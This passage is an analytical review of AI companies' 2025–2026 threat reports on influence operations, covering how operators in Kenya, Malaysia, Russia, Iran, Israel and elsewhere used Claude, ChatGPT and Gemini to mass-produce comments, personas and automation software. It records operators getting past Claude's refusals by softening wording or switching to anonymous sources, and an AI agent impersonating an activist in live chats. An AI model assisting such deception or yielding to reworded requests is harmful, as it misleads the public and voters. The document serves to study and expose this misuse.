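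Claude refused some of this work. It once identified a dossier as material for political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording and carried on. Claude's role also differed from the 2025 case, where it decided what each account did. In Malaysia, it wrote much of the software that managed the accounts. A ban stops further development, but it might not stop finished software that needs no model or can call a different one.

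The third seller, in Kenya, worked much more simply. The operator gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags, and asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets that would look like spontaneous comments. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity tariffs, while others said the opposition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election. The operator also used this template to advertise retail brands, under the name "Elkins Marketer". Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement and did not establish who, if anyone, had ordered the political posts. OpenAI had tipped off Anthropic after seeing a banned operator return to OpenAI's models.

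Anthropic rated the French and Malaysian operations Category Two on the Breakout Scale and the Kenyan one Category One. In the same report, it defines "uplift" as the additional harm an attacker can do with AI, judged by speed, scale and depth. It applies this measure to hacking but gives no uplift score for any of the influence cases. Instead, it describes the labour saved. For example, it says the model's main value to the Kenyan operator was volume and the appearance of authenticity. This is plausible, but Anthropic had no comparison with what the same people produced before they used Claude.

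Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* cites an earlier forecast that generative AI would bring more actors into influence operations and increase outsourcing. A lone Kenyan marketer and a Turkish software company fit this forecast well, but these cases don't show that influence for hire has grown, because labs report only the operators they catch and choose to write about.

### How state teams and political groups used Claude

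The other six cases in Anthropic's report involved state bodies or political causes:

| Operator | Main uses of Claude | Scale | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian speaker in the Central African Republic, linked to Politology | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts, forged government documents | Daily output for one FM station | Four |
| Four people supplying Russian state media | Articles, captions, voiceover scripts | From a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to broadcast copy | None given |
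| Three Iranian propaganda institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, personas, posts | Paid promotion on over 100 Iranian channels | Three |
| One supporter of the Awami League in Bangladesh | Invented news for videos | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, using 29 Claude accounts | Three |
| People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition movement | Impersonation, profiles of people in Iran, posts | Over 500 channels scraped | Two |
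| One person linked to UAE officials | Reports for a fake charity, UN testimony, dossiers on critics | About 300 fake influencer accounts | Three |

The Russian teams mostly used Claude for the work of a sub-editor. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, for instance, used it to turn Romanian and Moldovan news and opposition posts into Russian articles, which Sputnik and the news agency RIA Novosti then published. Anthropic found the widest genuine reach in cases like this, where the outlets already had readers and airtime. It could not say how much of the outlets' output had passed through Claude, so their reach does not measure the model's contribution.

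In the Central African Republic, the operator supplied scripts to Radio Lengo Songo, a station the Wagner Group had founded. The operator also used Claude to write staff contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, score employees' articles and recommend whom to dismiss. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, a label that could have exposed them to action by the security forces, the operator switched to anonymous sources.

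Anthropic learned of that case from the investigators behind All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026). The Claude and ChatGPT invoices they had obtained listed a Western name and the address of a flat in central Madrid. Those details could belong to any foreign freelancer, which may help explain why the subscription did not stand out.

How much an operation automates does not clearly depend on whether a state team or a firm runs it. The Bangladeshi operator was neither a state team nor a firm, as far as Anthropic could tell, and had a program that requested 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image prompts at a time. A second program could schedule videos on YouTube. The people linked to the MEK shared an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps, with memory files that let it keep working without a person directing each session.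 They had it copy a real activist's style from about 8,400 Telegram posts and hold live conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI.

That last operation is only in Category Two, although its profiles of people inside Iran included their arrest histories and could have put them in danger. Anthropic also seems to apply the scale unevenly. It put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos had appeared on several services. But that category also requires an operation to reach several communities, and Anthropic had no evidence of a wider audience.

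The UAE case contains a larger inconsistency. In its list of trends, Anthropic refers to ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". In the case study, it says that the operator wrote testimony for two people to deliver, but that it could not confirm whether the testimony reached its audience. If somebody did deliver the testimony, it could matter more than the 300 influencer accounts.

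### Meta's network in Israel

The largest commercial network in these reports by number of accounts came from Israel. In August 2026, Meta reported removing 215 Facebook accounts, four Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. It judged that the operators were probably working for several clients. The network targeted France, Britain, Australia, Iran, Togo, Gabon, Angola and the United States.

The operators called their method "Mother-Child". They set up main accounts that posed as local news sources, religious organisations or political activists, then surrounded them with automated fake accounts. The software behind the fake accounts used an AI service's API, an interface that lets one program call another, to generate comments that fitted each post. The comments were meant to boost engagement on the main accounts so that they would reach more people.

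The network's messages varied by country. In France, it criticised candidates in the 2026 municipal elections and spread claims about "Islamization". It also ran anti-Muslim and anti-immigrant campaigns in Britain and Australia, posted partisan material in Togo and Gabon, and attacked the governments of Iran and Angola. A small cluster of bots commented on the mayoral race in New York. The operators could reuse the same method for each cause, which makes commercial sense even if the clients were unrelated.

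About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, and about 32,500 followed a Page. Meta does not say how many of these followers were real. The operators spent only about $100 on advertising, so they did not buy this following through Meta's ads. Even if all the accounts Meta removed were followers, they would make up less than 1% of the Instagram total. But the operators could have bought followers elsewhere or acquired accounts that already had them. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that buys fake engagement each year to test the platforms, found in its sixth test that fake engagement was still widely available.

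Meta found the network through its own investigation. The comments may have been hard to recognise individually, but a thousand accounts repeatedly commenting on the same few main accounts form a visible pattern.

### Pitches and quotas

OpenAI's commercial cases involved more manual work. In June 2025, OpenAI reported on "High Five", an operation connected to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. The operator pasted social media posts about Philippine politics into ChatGPT and asked it to suggest themes for replies, then asked for large batches of comments on each theme. The comments were usually no more than ten words, in English or a mixture of English and Tagalog. Most of the comments praised President Bongbong Marcos or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte.

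Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under videos on five channels that the operation ran. Facebook accounts, typically with no friends, posted other comments under reports by mainstream news outlets. The operation also used ChatGPT to write pitches and statistical analyses of the campaign, probably for current and future clients.

"Sneer Review", a Chinese operation in the same OpenAI report, also generated comments in bulk. Its operators had ChatGPT write a performance review of their work, whereas the Philippine company wanted material to show customers.

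The operation that OpenAI called "Trolling Stone" seems to have used a hired operator for part of a larger campaign. It defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina in 2025. Users in several countries, including Armenia and Uruguay, wrote to ChatGPT mostly in Russian, while a user in Pakistan connected to a for-hire actor wrote in English. Together they produced articles and comments in Argentinian Spanish for Facebook Pages that posed as Argentinian news outlets and for accounts devoted to the Rudnev case.

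They also targeted Rolling Stone's Argentinian edition, which had published a critical article about Rudnev. Fake accounts complained about its journalism under unrelated music posts. Some linked to an article that supposedly refuted the magazine. A Russian-speaking user had edited that article with ChatGPT the day before it appeared under a Spanish-sounding byline.

The user in Pakistan once asked ChatGPT for help with instructions from elsewhere in the operation. They required each fake account to post 20 times a day and the user to send daily progress reports. A quota like this is easy to check from another country, but it rewards posting even if nobody reads the posts. Typical Facebook posts got fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI still rated the operation at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites in Argentina had published some of the operation's articles, though OpenAI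 could not establish how they got there.

The Kenya and Trolling Stone cases both came after Anthropic's 2025 case, so operators have only partly moved from using AI to write posts to using it to run accounts. For a small campaign, it may be easier to pay somebody to paste in comments than to build a system that posts them.

### Why clients usually stay unnamed

A client is partly paying for deniability, and the companies' evidence makes it hard to identify who the client is. An operator can ask a model for 50 tweets about a minister without naming the client in the prompt. The contract and the payment usually fall outside that evidence. If a public relations agency hired the operator, even the operator might not know the final client.

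The content shows who might benefit, but that does not establish who ordered it. One request on the Malaysian platform was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. But the company was also seeking a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success, so some of its work could have been a demonstration for potential customers. Anthropic does not say that the prime minister ordered the views or knew about them.

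Outside investigators have the same difficulty. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* described more than 400 accounts that appeared to have worked for various clients over several years. Since November 2025, they had posted thousands of times on subjects that mattered to the chipmaker Nvidia, usually siding with it against limits on sales to China. Nvidia said it had tried and failed to identify the source. Someone else with an interest in chip sales could have paid for the posts without telling the company.

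Sponsors are easier to identify when the operators work for them directly. The Iranian users hid their location with VPNs but told Claude which institutions they worked for and what their jobs were. In the UAE case, a file of standing instructions named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work, which helped Anthropic attribute the operation with high confidence.

A seller's own infrastructure can also expose a customer. The Citizen Lab's *BlackCore's Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) examined the systems of BlackCore, an Israeli company, and found that the company had trained government employees in Angola and supervised them as they launched an influence operation. Press reports have also linked BlackCore to campaigns around the French municipal elections. The Israeli network in Meta's report targeted both Angola and France, but Meta does not name BlackCore, and the network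 attacked the Angolan government. It would be odd for a firm to attack a government while training its staff, though a training exercise or a second client might explain it.

### Real engagement or more posts

Most of the figures point to more posts. High Five produced at least thousands of comments, but none that OpenAI found got more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. Its operator wanted to flood the comment sections of news reports, but its several hundred comments on one report by the broadcaster ABS-CBN were a small part of about 23,000. Most of LKM's thousands of articles got little visible response.

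Automation can also hide the lack of an audience. In Sneer Review, OpenAI counted 220 generated comments about a TikTok video that displayed only 199 comments, so most of the apparent discussion probably came from the operators. The Malaysian dashboard recorded figures in the millions for one senior official's account, but the platform was built partly to produce such figures. A client who looks only at the totals could easily mistake them for public support.

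The comments might still work indirectly, by causing a platform's recommendation system to show a post to real people. High Five's five channels had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers each. Some of their videos had more than a million views, but others had fewer than 100, so the method was unreliable at best. OpenAI also warned that the figures might not be authentic. Meta's Israeli network is the most likely case of a real effect, because it had a large following and a tiny advertising budget. Meta could test this by comparing how many real users saw the main accounts' posts before and after the automated comments began, but it has not published those figures.

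Anthropic says it stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so their failure doesn't show what they would have achieved in another six months. Even a large audience wouldn't show that anyone changed their mind, and DiResta still considers that effect uncertain for AI-assisted campaigns in general. A firm can stay in business without establishing whether it changes minds, as long as its clients keep paying for the numbers on the dashboard.

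## Doppelganger and the other networks Meta removed in 2026

Doppelganger may be the clearest example of an operation that continues without an audience. This Russian campaign has tried for years to run political ads on Facebook, but Meta says its systems usually block the ads before anyone sees them. Meta said in February 2025 that the operators keep trying because clients pay them to. By August 2026, the organisations behind Doppelganger had also started smaller and more varied campaigns, according to Meta. In one, operators used AI to make matching photos and videos of people who did not exist.

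Meta's August report also summarises nine other networks, including the Burke Institute's and the Israeli one. Meta claims that every network in the report used generative AI, but it describes that use in only seven of the nine summaries, so readers can only partly check the claim. The uses it describes range from memes to automated commenting.

### Memes to nowhere

Doppelganger got its name from websites that imitated real news outlets. Meta first reported on it in 2022, at the same time as two research groups, EU DisinfoLab and DFRLab. That December, Meta attributed it to two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura National Technology. The EU sanctioned both companies in 2023, and the US Treasury did the same in 2024. Meta also found links to people associated with MGIMO, a Moscow university, and thinks several groups of operators run the operation.

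Meta kept blocking the imitation websites, and by late 2024 the operators had stopped linking to them on Facebook. They took over non-political Pages, such as one from Vietnam and one from the Philippines, and tried to place ads from them. A typical ad was an image with a short slogan. Meta thinks the operators left out links and put the words inside the image to get past automated filters. They also used pictures that resembled politicians instead of naming them.

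Meta calls these ads "memes to nowhere". A reader has nothing to click on and little reason to follow a hijacked Page from another continent, so even an ad that got through could do little more than leave an impression on somebody scrolling past. Meta's claim that the campaign fails is therefore believable, even though it does not say how many ads it blocked or how many people saw the rest.

In late January 2026, the ads suddenly stopped for more than a month. They returned in March, aimed at Hungary before its election. The new ads criticised the EU's relations with Hungary and claimed that the opposition Tisza party would enrich its inner circle with taxpayers' money. Meta says it detected and removed this activity before the vote. In late May, the operators went back to targeting France and Germany but dropped Israel, which had been their third main target. Meta does not explain the pause,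 which it could observe only on its own services.

A separate Russian network prepared more carefully for the same election. Its operators created some of their Pages months in advance and posted legitimate news on them. Just before the campaign began, they renamed the Pages all at once and used undeclared political ads to promote articles from invented news sites. They spent about $1,400 on ads, and about 15,200 accounts followed the Pages.

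Doppelganger looked different on X. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), by the private investigations company Alethea, describes a wave of activity from October. More than 50 personas, mostly posing as Israelis or French voters, posted once each. Over 1,000 other accounts then quoted those posts in reply threads under politicians, news outlets and sports accounts. The quote posts had no added text, so keyword searches would miss them. Alethea estimates that these accounts made at least 150,000 such posts in three days.

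Many of the personas' links led through a chain of redirects to copies of the Israeli site Walla! and the French publications Le Parisien and Le Point. The operators had registered the copies' web addresses in May 2025 and held them in reserve for 17 months. The campaign targeted the American midterms, the Israeli election and France's 2027 presidential race. By October, the operators were using cloned news sites and targeting Israel on X, both of which they had stopped doing on Facebook. They still got little authentic engagement, according to Alethea.

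### The Social Design Agency and ANO Dialog

Meta removed several groups of accounts linked to the Social Design Agency. One group consisted of 10 Facebook accounts, four Instagram accounts and seven Pages. About 1,300 accounts followed the Pages. The group promoted invented news brands such as "Pulse NWS Media" and ran ads for two websites that posed as local media for the EU and Ukraine. The ads used redirects and geofencing (showing a page only to visitors from chosen places), methods Meta had seen Doppelganger use in 2023 and 2024.

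ANO Dialog is a Russian organisation that the Moscow city government founded in 2019. The US Department of Justice had already linked it to Doppelganger's early infrastructure, and Meta now says it is taking a more active part in campaigns abroad. Meta's main evidence of a current connection is that Doppelganger and a recent ANO Dialog network outsourced work to the same contractor, which Meta does not name. This is limited evidence, since the contractor could have worked for both without the two being in contact.

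One of ANO Dialog's networks tried to influence Armenia's parliamentary election in June 2026. It supported the Strong Armenia party and the Russian-Armenian billionaire Samvel Karapetyan. It targeted voters in Armenia and Armenians living in Germany, France and the United States. The operators invented a media brand called "Ar Media" and also promoted real news articles that suited their message. About 9,600 accounts followed its Facebook Pages and 10,400 followed its Instagram accounts.

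Meta's example of a persona from this network is "Ani", supposedly a 25-year-old who split her time between Berlin and Yerevan and gave honest opinions about Armenia. Meta thinks she was probably AI-generated. The operators also used AI to make videos in which the personas looked like their profile photos, which Meta says would previously have taken significant manual effort. Researchers can sometimes expose a fake persona by tracing its stolen photo to the real person, as they did with the supposed Norwegian scholar Manuel Godsin, but they can't do this when the face is AI-generated.

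The network's effect on the election would be hard to isolate because Karapetyan's party was also getting a lot of other coordinated promotion. According to InternetUA's *Політики масово купують публікації у соцмережах і медіа на тлі виборів* (2026), Reporters Without Borders found that 49 Facebook pages published the same interview with Karapetyan within 14 minutes on 23 May. In it, he denied representing the Kremlin's interests. Dozens of pages had spent years gathering hundreds of thousands of followers with entertainment or religious posts before turning to politics. Reporters Without Borders thought that politicians were paying for such coverage, and voters who saw Ani's posts may well have seen far more of it.

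ANO Dialog and a Russian PR firm, Yus-Media, ran another network that combined propaganda with opinion polling. The operators often asked leading questions in their surveys, then advertised the answers as trustworthy statistics. In Moldova, they used a fictitious research institute that GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, had already exposed. In the United States, they placed flattering articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, on news sites that publish for a fee. They also promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about him.

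At the same time, the operators surveyed Americans on whether they had a positive view of Dmitriev. This is a rare case of operators trying to measure opinions rather than count posts or views. But people who answer a survey they come across online are a poor sample of the public, and a single survey would not show whether the articles had changed anyone's mind. Meta published no results.

Meta believes its enforcement forces operators to keep changing their methods, which "degrades the quality of their campaigns". The memes that led nowhere fit this explanation, but the Armenian network doesn't, because its personas and media brand required much more care. The elections in Hungary and Armenia could also explain why the methods varied, since a client who wants to influence a particular vote needs local material regardless of what Meta does.

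### Personas, workflows and video

Meta identifies three trends in how operators use AI. One is the spread of "full-stack synthetic personas" like the Burke Institute's invented analysts. Operators used to generate little more than a profile photo, but they can now add videos and background material such as a biography. This makes a persona more convincing to somebody who checks several parts of its profile.

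Meta also reports "industrialized AI workflows", in which operators build a model into software that creates and distributes content with little human involvement. It says it disrupted several networks that were experimenting with this, but describes only one in any detail, the Israeli network that generated comments through an AI service. The hundred accounts that Anthropic found in 2025 are further evidence that such systems exist, but two cases don't show that they are common. Meta also says in the August report that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still prevent full automation, and that it had not yet seen extensive use of AI agents.

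The remaining trend is usable video. Operators linked to Russia and Iran, and some who worked for hire, made talking-head clips, animations or video ads. Meta could still use forensic analysis to identify most of the videos it reviewed, but ordinary viewers don't examine videos that way. Meta infers from the number and variety of the videos that operators find them valuable. That may be right, but operators might also make more videos because video has become cheap to produce. Meta does not compare the videos' engagement with that of other posts.

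Meta had described much of this in its March 2026 report, which covered networks removed in late 2025. Meta attributed one of them to Inter-Services Public Relations, the Pakistani military's media wing. The operators posed as journalists and activists from Balochistan, a province with a separatist movement, and promoted national unity and the central government. They used AI to write articles, posts and comments in several languages, to make video interviews with photorealistic journalists, and to identify potential targets.

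Even these operators took some profile pictures from real people. Meta began that investigation after a tip from a company it does not name. An AI lab is a plausible source, because a search for targets appears in a chatbot's records but not in the resulting posts.

In December 2025, Meta concluded that AI lowered barriers for operators and made them more efficient, but that its own behavioural and technical defences "remain robust". Meta kept that conclusion in August 2026 but warned that the underlying dynamics had changed. It now says AI-generated content has gone from an "occasional tactic employed by the most resourced actors" to a nearly standard one.

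The earlier part of that comparison fits Meta's own cases poorly. Meta mentioned AI in two of the three new networks in its February 2025 report. It linked one to a consulting firm in Benin and the other to a marketing firm with an office in Ghana. Neither firm was obviously among the world's best-resourced operators. The networks used AI for simple things: profile photos, images and comments. Judging by these few cases, the amount operators can make with AI has changed more since late 2024 than which operators use it.

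### The claim that every network used AI

Meta writes that every network it disrupted and described in the August report used "some form of generative AI that we could identify". Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) puts it slightly more cautiously and more broadly, saying that Meta finds AI in "virtually every" influence network it disrupts. The nine case summaries contain the following details:

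| Origin | Main targets | Followers | Ad spending | AI use Meta describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Spain | France, seven African countries | 184,200 (Pages), 5,400 (Instagram) | $21,400 | None |
| Israel | Eight countries, including France and Britain | 32,500 (Pages), 248,000 (Instagram) | $100 | Automated comments |
| Iran | Nigeria, South Africa and three other African countries | 12,800 (Pages), 4,200 (Instagram), 400 (Group) | None reported | Polished graphics |
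| Russia | Hungary | 15,200 (Pages) | $1,400 | Content from fake news sites |
| Russia (Burke Institute) | France and other Western countries | 200 (Pages), 200 (Instagram) | $6,400 | Profile photos, videos and background material |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria | Europe, United States | 500 (Instagram) | None reported | Website articles |
| Russia | Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | 64,600 (Pages) | $27,600 | None |
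| Iran | Azerbaijan | 23,600 (Pages), 77,200 (Instagram) | None reported | Images, and videos with invented characters |
| Iran | United States | 79,400 (Instagram) | None reported | Some content, including memes |

Meta describes a use of AI in seven of the nine networks. It also gives account figures for three other networks run by the Social Design Agency or ANO Dialog, and mentions AI in only one of them, the Armenian network. That brings the total to eight of twelve networks.

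The four omissions don't disprove Meta's claim. Meta's account of the main Doppelganger campaign doesn't mention AI either, although OpenAI caught Doppelganger's operators using its models in 2024. Some details may also be among the technical indicators that Meta released separately. Meta listed the Benin network's AI profile photos among such indicators in February 2025. But readers can't check the claim for a third of these networks from the August report alone.

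Meta also does not explain how it identified the AI. When it said that a model had written the comments in the Ghanaian case, it cited OpenAI's report. If Meta still depends on AI labs to recognise generated text, it could easily miss some. Its claim would then be true of every network but understate how much AI each one used.

Meta described AI use for two of three networks in February 2025, three of six in March 2026 and seven of nine in August, so the share fell and then rose. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, and they partly depend on what Meta thought worth mentioning.

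A network counts as having used AI whether it generated a single profile photo or ran a system that writes thousands of comments, so the label becomes less useful for understanding how a network worked as more networks use AI for something. The Iranian network aimed at Africa made its graphics with AI but used pictures of local people, overlaid with activist symbols, for its profiles. The operator of the Ukrainian and Bulgarian network, apparently a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria, used a language model to write articles for a set of fake local news sites. One group of the network's accounts also posted identical text in quick succession, which suggests a script, but a script can do that without a language model.

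### Bought audiences and borrowed ones

The two networks for which Meta describes no specific use of AI account for about 86% of the ad spending in the table. In Meta's March report, the three such networks accounted for about 87%. Meta says that both networks in the August report also used AI, so these figures don't mean that operators choose between buying ads and using AI. Meta may have written about what stood out, which in these cases was the advertising and the effort to hide who was behind it.

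The network in France and Spain apparently relied on freelancers working for Russians. Its operators ran patriotic ads without political content, which avoided Meta's rules on political advertising. Once the ads had attracted real followers, the operators began adding political posts, some hostile to Ukraine and others in favour of military cooperation between Russia and the Sahel. The network spent about 12 cents on ads per Page follower. Doppelganger's approach is almost the opposite, because it starts over with each ad.

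The other network came from Russia and included people previously suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company known for interfering in the 2016 American election. It impersonated Ukrainian politicians on Telegram, posed as local news agencies in Libya, and made videos intended to influence an extradition case. Its advertising cost about 43 cents per follower, more than the first network's but far less than the Burke Institute's.

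Follower counts can be misleading. The network in Ghana had about 880,000 Instagram followers, but Meta found that the vast majority were outside Ghana, and it suspected fake engagement. An Iranian network in the March report had about 41,000 Instagram followers but got negligible engagement from real communities.

A Meta spokesperson gave Axios a rough assessment of the Iranian network aimed at the United States, calling its reach "moderate" and its engagement "meaningful but limited". The network had only 35 accounts and no reported advertising, but its Instagram meme accounts, which criticised Republicans and commented on immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, gathered about 79,400 followers. The operators posed as American students, activists and graphic designers. They also tagged real journalists and politicians and messaged them to propose collaborating, but nobody agreed.

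It is unclear whether AI helped the network find its audience. Meta says only that the operators used AI to generate some of the content, and political memes were popular long before generative AI. Axios nevertheless called the network an "AI operation" in its headline.

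## Google's and Microsoft's reports on state operators

Google could in principle trace an operator's script from the Gemini prompt to the view count of the finished YouTube video, but its reports hardly ever do this. Google covers misuse of Gemini in one series and removed YouTube channels in another, and readers can rarely tell whether entries in the two series concern the same operators.

Microsoft's most useful findings on influence operations concern forged videos that Russian operators posted on other companies' services.

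### What influence operators asked Gemini in 2024

Google's first large study of Gemini misuse, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), examined both hackers and influence operators. According to TechTarget, the research covered 2024. The Hacker News' *AI for Cyber Operations* (2025) reports more than 57 groups with ties to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, but this is not a count of influence operations.

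FDD's *America's Adversaries Use AI for Malign Influence, But Not to Great Effect* (2025) notes that Iran accounted for three-quarters of influence operators' use of Gemini. Iranian operators asked it to write and rewrite articles, translate them, and suggest ways to reach more people. Chinese operators mostly used it for general research, and one network, DRAGONBRIDGE, accounted for about three-quarters of the Chinese activity. Russian operators used it for research, translation and writing.

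These shares cover only the use Google detected on its own model. Iran's share might be high because Iranian operators preferred Gemini, or because they were worse at hiding. The shares also don't measure how many people each country's operations reached, since an operator can ask a chatbot hundreds of questions and publish nothing.

Google concluded that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". It found that operators were using AI to save time on ordinary tasks, much as OpenAI had found in 2024.

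### The same finding, four times

The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers and influence operators, has updated the study in a series of reports. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, opens by announcing that adversaries no longer use AI just for productivity gains. This claim refers to hackers, some of whom had built malware that queried a language model while it ran. The report devotes four sentences to its findings on influence operations, where the operators were still using Gemini for productivity.

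The main new finding in November was that influence operators had asked Gemini to help them build software to automate part of their work. Google found no evidence that the automation had succeeded. It also had not found any of the articles they wrote with Gemini published anywhere.

The next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in February 2026, identified operators from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia. They were making political satire and propaganda, some of it intended for printed posters. Google again reported no breakthrough, no successful automation and no sightings of the content. It presumably learned about the posters from the prompts, and it is unclear whether anyone printed them.

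Google was better able to link hackers' prompts to their later actions. The same report describes a group that used Gemini to look for email addresses and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of them. It gives no comparable example for influence operations, which is surprising because OpenAI has repeatedly found its models' text on other companies' services, and Google runs a search engine. The operators may have edited the text heavily, turned it into speech, or never published it. Google may also have searched less thoroughly than OpenAI, since it doesn't explain how it searched. Its failure to find the content is therefore only weak evidence that the content had no audience.

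The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 repeats much of the February report's wording but adds that operators seemed to be getting better at building tools for their work, and that more of them were using AI-generated narration on contentious political subjects. Google still had not found the Gemini-made content in the wild or seen a breakthrough.

The May report's summary makes a more dramatic claim, that AI tools help operators fabricate "digital consensus" by producing deepfakes at scale, and gives the Russian campaign Operation Overload as an example. The detailed account covers only videos in which the operators seem to have cloned real journalists' voices, which Google inferred from how closely the voices matched. Google found the videos by monitoring the open internet and did not connect them to Gemini. The videos show that the operators can imitate a journalist, but not how many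 videos they made or whether anyone took the result for consensus.

*The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026), Google's overview of Russian influence activity, also describes growing use of AI for planning, research and content. AI is one of five tactics it highlights. The others are exploiting existing divisions in a society, combining propaganda with hacking, imitating the media, and sending messages directly by email, text or messaging app. Most of these predate generative AI. Sadowski and Wahlstrom think Russia's continued investment probably shows that the Kremlin considers such tactics cost-effective and successful. The Kremlin may believe this, but Doppelganger's blocked ads show that an operation can continue for years without much success.

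The September 2026 edition is subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy". Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* quotes its warning that groups were building "highly autonomous systems". Influence operators had apparently not reached that stage. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Iranian operators used generative AI to write prompts for image generators, which then made pictures for false personas. They also drafted texts that suited the Iranian state. Google saw productivity gains in translation, writing and building personas, but no major advance.

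Google also said it had not observed operators successfully deploying interactive AI bots in live influence campaigns. Yet Anthropic reported in the same month on the MEK-linked AI agent that talked to an activist's contacts, and Meta had already removed the Israeli network that posted automated comments. Google may not have seen these cases, or may not have counted them as successful. Either way, its statement doesn't show that operators are unable to deploy such bots.

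Google may also be getting less able to see how people use Gemini. The May report describes hackers who used software to pool several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, and others who tried to register accounts automatically. Google does not report that influence operators have done the same, but if they did, it might see only scattered requests from accounts with no obvious connection.

### DRAGONBRIDGE in the YouTube bulletins

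Google's bulletins of removed channels cover thousands of accounts with hardly any description, almost the reverse of its AI reports. A typical entry gives the number of channels, the country they were linked to, the language, and whom the content supported or criticised. It omits the channels' names and how many people watched them.

The largest recurring entry concerns a Chinese network that posts in Chinese and English about China and American foreign affairs. The bulletins don't name it, but Google's earlier reports call it DRAGONBRIDGE, and other companies call it Spamouflage. PPC Land's *Google terminates over 18,500 channels in Q3 2025 influence operations* counts about 11,500 Chinese-linked channels in that quarter, around 62% of the total. Google removed more than half of them in September.

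Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) gives no totals, but adding up its entries produces the following:

| Month in 2026 | Channels in the Chinese network | All channels removed | Chinese network's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2,254 | 4,651 | 48% |
| February | 2,602 | 5,236 | 50% |
| March | 1,096 | 5,843 | 19% |

Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) adds 1,763 Chinese channels for April and 5,090 for May. AI could have contributed to the increase, since a model can write scripts for thousands of videos, though it doesn't provide the channel that operators still need for each account. Google might also have found a large batch of channels that the operators had created months earlier. The bulletins don't give creation dates or video counts, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct.

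A network can also have many channels but a small audience. In a separate report, Google said it had disrupted more than 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in 2022. About 58% of the network's YouTube channels had no subscribers, and 42% of its videos had no views. The current bulletins would be much more informative if they included such figures.

The January 2025 study has the clearest evidence on whether AI helped DRAGONBRIDGE. From 2022, the network used a commercial AI service to make news presenters for its YouTube videos. It continued to publish AI-generated videos through 2024, and Google found that they had not brought significantly more engagement from real viewers. Google combined knowledge of the network's AI use with audience data, but the presenters came from another company's product, so even here Google did not trace a Gemini prompt to a YouTube video.

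The finding is also hard to generalize. DRAGONBRIDGE had hardly any audience to start with, and Google removed the channels when it discovered them. An AI presenter could still help an operation that had real subscribers or stayed online longer. The presenters in 2022 were probably not very convincing either. AI imagery was already in use by then, and Google's Mandiant team had been finding AI-generated profile photos in influence operations since 2019.

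Neither 2026 bulletin mentions AI in its entries on DRAGONBRIDGE, although Google had described the network's AI videos a year earlier. The bulletins credit leads from Meta and the research group DFRLab, but no entry credits an investigation of Gemini accounts. Google may not think an internal lead is worth mentioning. It may also keep Gemini data separate for legal or privacy reasons, though it has not said so.

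The two series overlap little by country. The February report on Gemini names Saudi Arabia, but the bulletin for January to March lists no campaign linked to that country. The Saudi operators could have published elsewhere, or Google could have removed them earlier. In the same three months, Google removed almost 3,600 channels for content that supported the Indonesian government, including 2,854 in a single action in March, but the AI reports don't mention any Indonesian operators.

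Much of the rest also concerned domestic politics, such as Indian parties or the governments of Bangladesh and Uzbekistan. In March, Google removed 206 US-linked channels that criticised the American government and 88 that supported it. The bulletins suggest that influence operations might seem to be mostly a Russian, Chinese and Iranian activity aimed at foreigners partly because of which AI cases the companies choose to describe in detail.

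The reports also show how persistent some operators are. In July 2025, Google removed 382 channels linked to "a Russian consulting firm" (*TAG Bulletin*, 2025). Bulletin entries for January to May 2026 list another 2,112 channels linked to an operator with the same description. If this is one firm, it can evidently replace its channels about as often as Google removes them.

### Microsoft's count of AI content

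In its *Digital Defense Report* of October 2025, Microsoft said it had identified more than 200 instances in July 2025 of Russia, China, Iran and North Korea using AI to create fake content. This was more than double the number for July 2024 and more than ten times the 2023 figure. The other companies mostly describe this activity without giving figures.

The increase is probably real, because the tools became much cheaper and better over those two years. But it's hard to tell from the number how much AI content there was. A single operator can quickly exceed 200 items, as shown by the thousands of articles from the French advertising agency that Anthropic exposed, though that agency doesn't belong in a count of these four states. Microsoft's analysts must therefore have counted something larger than single posts, or seen only a small part of what operators published.

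The trend could also partly reflect changes in Microsoft's detection work. Analysts who look harder for AI content, or get better tools, will find more of it even if operators don't change. They will also miss some of it, because good AI text leaves few artefacts. To separate these effects, Microsoft could have had the same analysts check equal-sized samples of posts from each year with the same method. The share of each sample that used AI would be more useful than a count of instances.

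Even a perfect count would not measure influence, because a thousand AI images that nobody sees would add as much to the count as a thousand popular ones. Microsoft's earlier work on Russian forgeries is better evidence about influence, because it compared how audiences responded to different kinds of fakes.

### Storm-1679 and its forged news videos

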